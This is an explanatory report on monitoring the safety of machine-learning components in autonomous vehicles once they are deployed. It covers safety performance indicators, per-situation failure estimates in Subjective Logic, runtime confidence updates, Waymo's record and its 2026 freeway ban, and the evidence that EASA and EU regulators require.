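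A fleet can also find undetected failures by comparing the recogniser's output with the cars' maps. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 50 stop signs a day, and the recogniser misses 0.115% of them without raising a flag. The maps list nearly all of those signs, so the comparison should find about 58 unflagged misses a day. Someone has to check them, because the authorities may have removed a sign that is still on the map. The count also leaves out new and temporary signs that the maps don't list.

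If the rate of silent misses rose to 0.2%, the fleet would record about 100 a day, and the manufacturer would notice within a day or two. A district with 1% of the traffic would need more than three months to produce as much data.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, formalizes such measurements as safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* explains that each indicator has a threshold and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. An ordinary performance indicator, by contrast, may have nothing to do with safety, such as the number of rides per day.

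Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents and interventions by human drivers. Leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence outputs, give earlier warning. The stop-sign argument could use the indicators below.

| Claim | Indicator | Type | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser rarely misses a sign without a warning | Silent misses at mapped signs | Lagging | 0.175% of encounters |
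| The car rarely encounters signs outside its domain | Share of such encounters in fleet records | Leading | 0.05% |
| Conditions resemble those in the tests | Flag rate in each region | Leading | Twice the rate in testing |
| The car responds safely to every warning | Flagged signs where the car failed to stop | Lagging | None allowed |

An indicator can also fail. If a fault stops the cars from uploading their records, the number of recorded misses falls to zero. Ratiu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the safety case should include separate monitors for the indicators.

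### A failure estimate for each situation

A fleet-wide indicator can hide a dangerous situation, just as an average over test images can. *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, proposes a four-step method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation.

1. Engineers list the conditions that affect the component, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time of day (day or night). Every combination is a situation, so these three conditions produce eight.
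2. For each situation, they count the component's successes *r* and failures *s*. The estimated success rate is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 50% and approaches the observed rate as cases accumulate.
3. Each new case from the field updates the counts. If the car is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.
4. The overall success rate is the sum over situations of (share of use × estimated success rate).

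The field cases can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a car without controlling it. CUBICS records each estimate in Subjective Logic, the notation of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that Herd and Burton used for construction signs. The uncertainty is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), where *r* + *s* is the number of cases, so it falls from 1 with no data to about 0.02 after 100 cases.

The researchers tested the method on YOLOv12, an object detector, using labelled photographs from a large driving dataset. The table shows how many of the people in the photographs the detector found.

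| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate but enough to show a problem. If the detector found 65% of people in fog, it would find 5 or fewer out of 22 only about 6 times in 100,000. This assumes the 22 detections are independent, though several people may have been in the same photograph. *CUBICS* recommends restricting use in such conditions or first collecting more data in them.

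Weighting the situations gave the same overall figure as pooling them, 65.3%, because the weights came from the same photographs. The two estimates differ when the mix of situations changes in use. Fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 0.09% of the people in the test. If it accounted for 5% in use, the weighted estimate would fall to about 63.3%, while the pooled estimate would stay the same until new data arrived.

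The weighted estimate also had 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, as if it were based on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. *CUBICS* presents this as a more realistic reflection of rare situations and of not knowing how often each one occurs. But if the photographs are a random sample of real use, the pooled count already accounts for both, and dividing it into situations doesn't make the average less certain. Most of the extra uncertainty seems to come from the way Subjective Logic combines opinions, and the separate estimates for each situation are more useful than the weighted one.

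Those estimates depend on assigning each case to the right situation. When the researchers moved some clear-day cases into other situations, the estimates became too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. The fog estimate is sensitive to even a low error rate. If the system wrongly labelled just 1% of the clear-day cases as fog, this would add about 42 people, 27 of them found, and double the fog estimate to about 50%.

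The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations, and a failure-free test of 4,600 images in each would take about 270 million images. Engineers therefore have to merge situations, which can hide differences again. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old evidence as much weight as new, so a long good record could mask a recent decline.

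The evidence for updating from field data is weaker than the evidence for splitting up a test set. *CUBICS* tested the updates in a simulation with 5,000 cycles and eight situations. The estimates approached the true failure rates and remained less certain in rare situations. But the simulation always revealed both the true situation and whether the component had failed, which a car on the road often can't determine.

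### Updating a claim while the car drives

*A Subjective Logic-based method* goes further and changes the belief in a safety claim during operation. Its example is the cone detector that found 95.66% of cones in testing.

1. For each image, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed. If it missed half or more, the image counts as a violation.
2. After ten images, the monitor converts the counts into an opinion. Seven good images and three violations give a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.
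3. The method adds this evidence to the existing evidence for the claim, which reduces the uncertainty.
4. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to how strongly the ten images count against the claim.

The last step deliberately departs from Bayesian inference, in which three more failures after thousands of test cases would hardly change the estimate. A penalty that removed a quarter of the belief would immediately reduce it from 0.95 to about 0.71. Good images then gradually restore the belief.

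The researchers tried this in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim fell immediately and recovered slowly, ending lower than it began. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced little evidence.

These results show that the rule reacts as its designers intended, but they don't show that a belief of 0.71 predicts a particular failure rate. An engineer can therefore use the figure as an alarm, but not to calculate undetected failures. The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, which the monitor would have to get from another source on a real road.

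The threshold in the example is too lenient to support the claim as well. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every image would never cause a violation, so belief in its performance would keep rising. The method also treats successive groups of ten images as independent, although they often show the same cones.

### Whether live data should change a critical claim

A good objection to updating confidence in a critical claim from live data is that a month without failures can raise confidence while providing little evidence about rare failures. A thousand vehicles running continuously collect about 720,000 hours in a month, a tiny part of the 3 billion needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. An operator who sees confidence rising may relax a restriction when the new evidence doesn't justify doing so. Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much a month without failures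 can raise confidence, but it still depends on assumptions that live data may not test.

Live data can trigger a review of a claim without settling it. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) attach a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95, to a claim. If confidence drops below that minimum, the system reopens the claim. Engineers then classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decide which evidence to produce again. For low-impact claims, software can repeat checks that need few resources, while people handle the high-stakes claims.

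*A Subjective Logic-based method* suggests recording every decision for auditors and acting only when a drop persists, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. Waiting suits a gradual decline, but it would be a mistake after a car has driven through a stop sign at speed.

Most of the objection disappears if live data can restrict a system automatically but only human review can lift the restriction or extend the operating domain. A misleadingly good month then can't loosen any limits by itself, though a false alarm will still reduce service somewhat. Whether such a process works in practice remains an open question. Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrated only the pre-deployment part of their process, on a scenario with a nuclear inspection robot.

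Developers also have to track which version of the system each piece of evidence refers to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes written contracts that state the conditions in which a component should work and the requirements its outputs should satisfy. It recommends that developers version these contracts and revise them along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. Without such records, an engineer could count miles driven with an old recogniser as evidence for a new one.

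### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis have a strong overall safety record. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,030. An independent study over roughly 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies may count different kinds of crash, but both found far fewer crashes for Waymo.

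On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the recurring incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the ban remains until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem.

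Waymo then paused all freeway rides but continued city rides. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The record and the ban are compatible because so little of the driving takes place in construction closures. Suppose closures account for 1 mile in 100,000, or about 2,700 of the 271 million. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's figures. Even if Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 100 times that rate inside closures, they would have had about one in total, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. An injury count also leaves out cars that enter a work zone and hit nobody. Those entries should be counted in a leading indicator for the claim that the cars stay out of closed roads.

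The department banned all freeway driving, although the failures involved closures and police vehicles. The broader ban is easier to enforce because a car can identify a freeway from its map, but it probably can't reliably recognise a new closure, given that cars drove into them. The later incidents were also direct evidence against Waymo's claim after May that its changes worked, however many safe miles the cars had driven elsewhere.

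### What regulators ask for

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for both kinds of evidence. For the system as a whole, it wants evidence from within the operating domain, including robustness tests, representative data and control over software versions. For individual outputs, it asks how alerts, overrides and recovery work, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also expects an explanation of how the operator will detect data drift, declining performance and incidents after deployment.

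The amount of evidence needed depends on how much people rely on the output. Under EASA's approach, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

EASA's formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), these are meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

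EASA's latest draft guidance, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. A confidence score that only prompts a pilot to check something is useless in those operations, so the applicant must show that the automatic response is safe.

The aviation proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through its own safety rules. The Act requires such systems to log events automatically, have a stated accuracy and allow a person to override them. It doesn't set a general failure rate or require a confidence score for each output.

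The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the main EU aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

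Road regulators are further behind on monitoring in service. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls such assessment "conceptual, not yet operational". A United Nations group on vehicle rules is drafting a reference document on AI. Its agenda, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes continuous monitoring, assurance arguments and the use of several sources of evidence.

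### When to restrict use or test again

A manufacturer should choose its triggers before release, when it isn't yet under pressure to keep a service running. For the stop-sign recogniser, they might look like this.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Needed before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers change the recogniser, signal or threshold | Run the new version only in shadow mode | New measurements of the failure rate and the share of failures flagged |
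| Silent misses at mapped signs exceed 0.175% | Slow down at every junction in the affected area | Labelled cases that identify the cause, and a test of the correction |
| The flag rate in one region doubles, or falls by half, for a week | Label a random sample of outputs from that region | Evidence that undetected failures are still within the limit |
| The authorities announce a new sign design | Exclude the affected roads before the signs appear | A test on the new design |
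| A car fails to respond safely to a flag | Give the signal no credit in the safety argument | A corrected response, tested at the speeds in use |
| A serious failure recurs after a correction | Stop using the whole type of road or area where it occurs | Enough encounters without a failure, and a review by people who didn't design the correction |
| Cars stop sending records, or the review date passes | Treat the affected claims as unsupported | Complete records and a new review |

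The numerical thresholds need checking for false alarms. In the fleet that records about 58 silent misses a day, the limit of 0.175% corresponds to about 88 misses a day. If the true rate stayed the same, chance would push the count that high only about once in 20 years. If the true rate rose to 0.25%, the count would almost certainly pass 88 on the first day. The same limit would work badly in the small district, where one or two misses in a day would exceed it. There the manufacturer should count misses over a longer period and investigate each serious miss separately.

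Lifting a restriction requires new evidence because a correction creates a new version of the system. For example, to show with 95% confidence that its corrected cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 construction closures, a manufacturer needs the cars to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one. It can collect that evidence using cars with an attentive human driver while the driverless service stays off the freeway.
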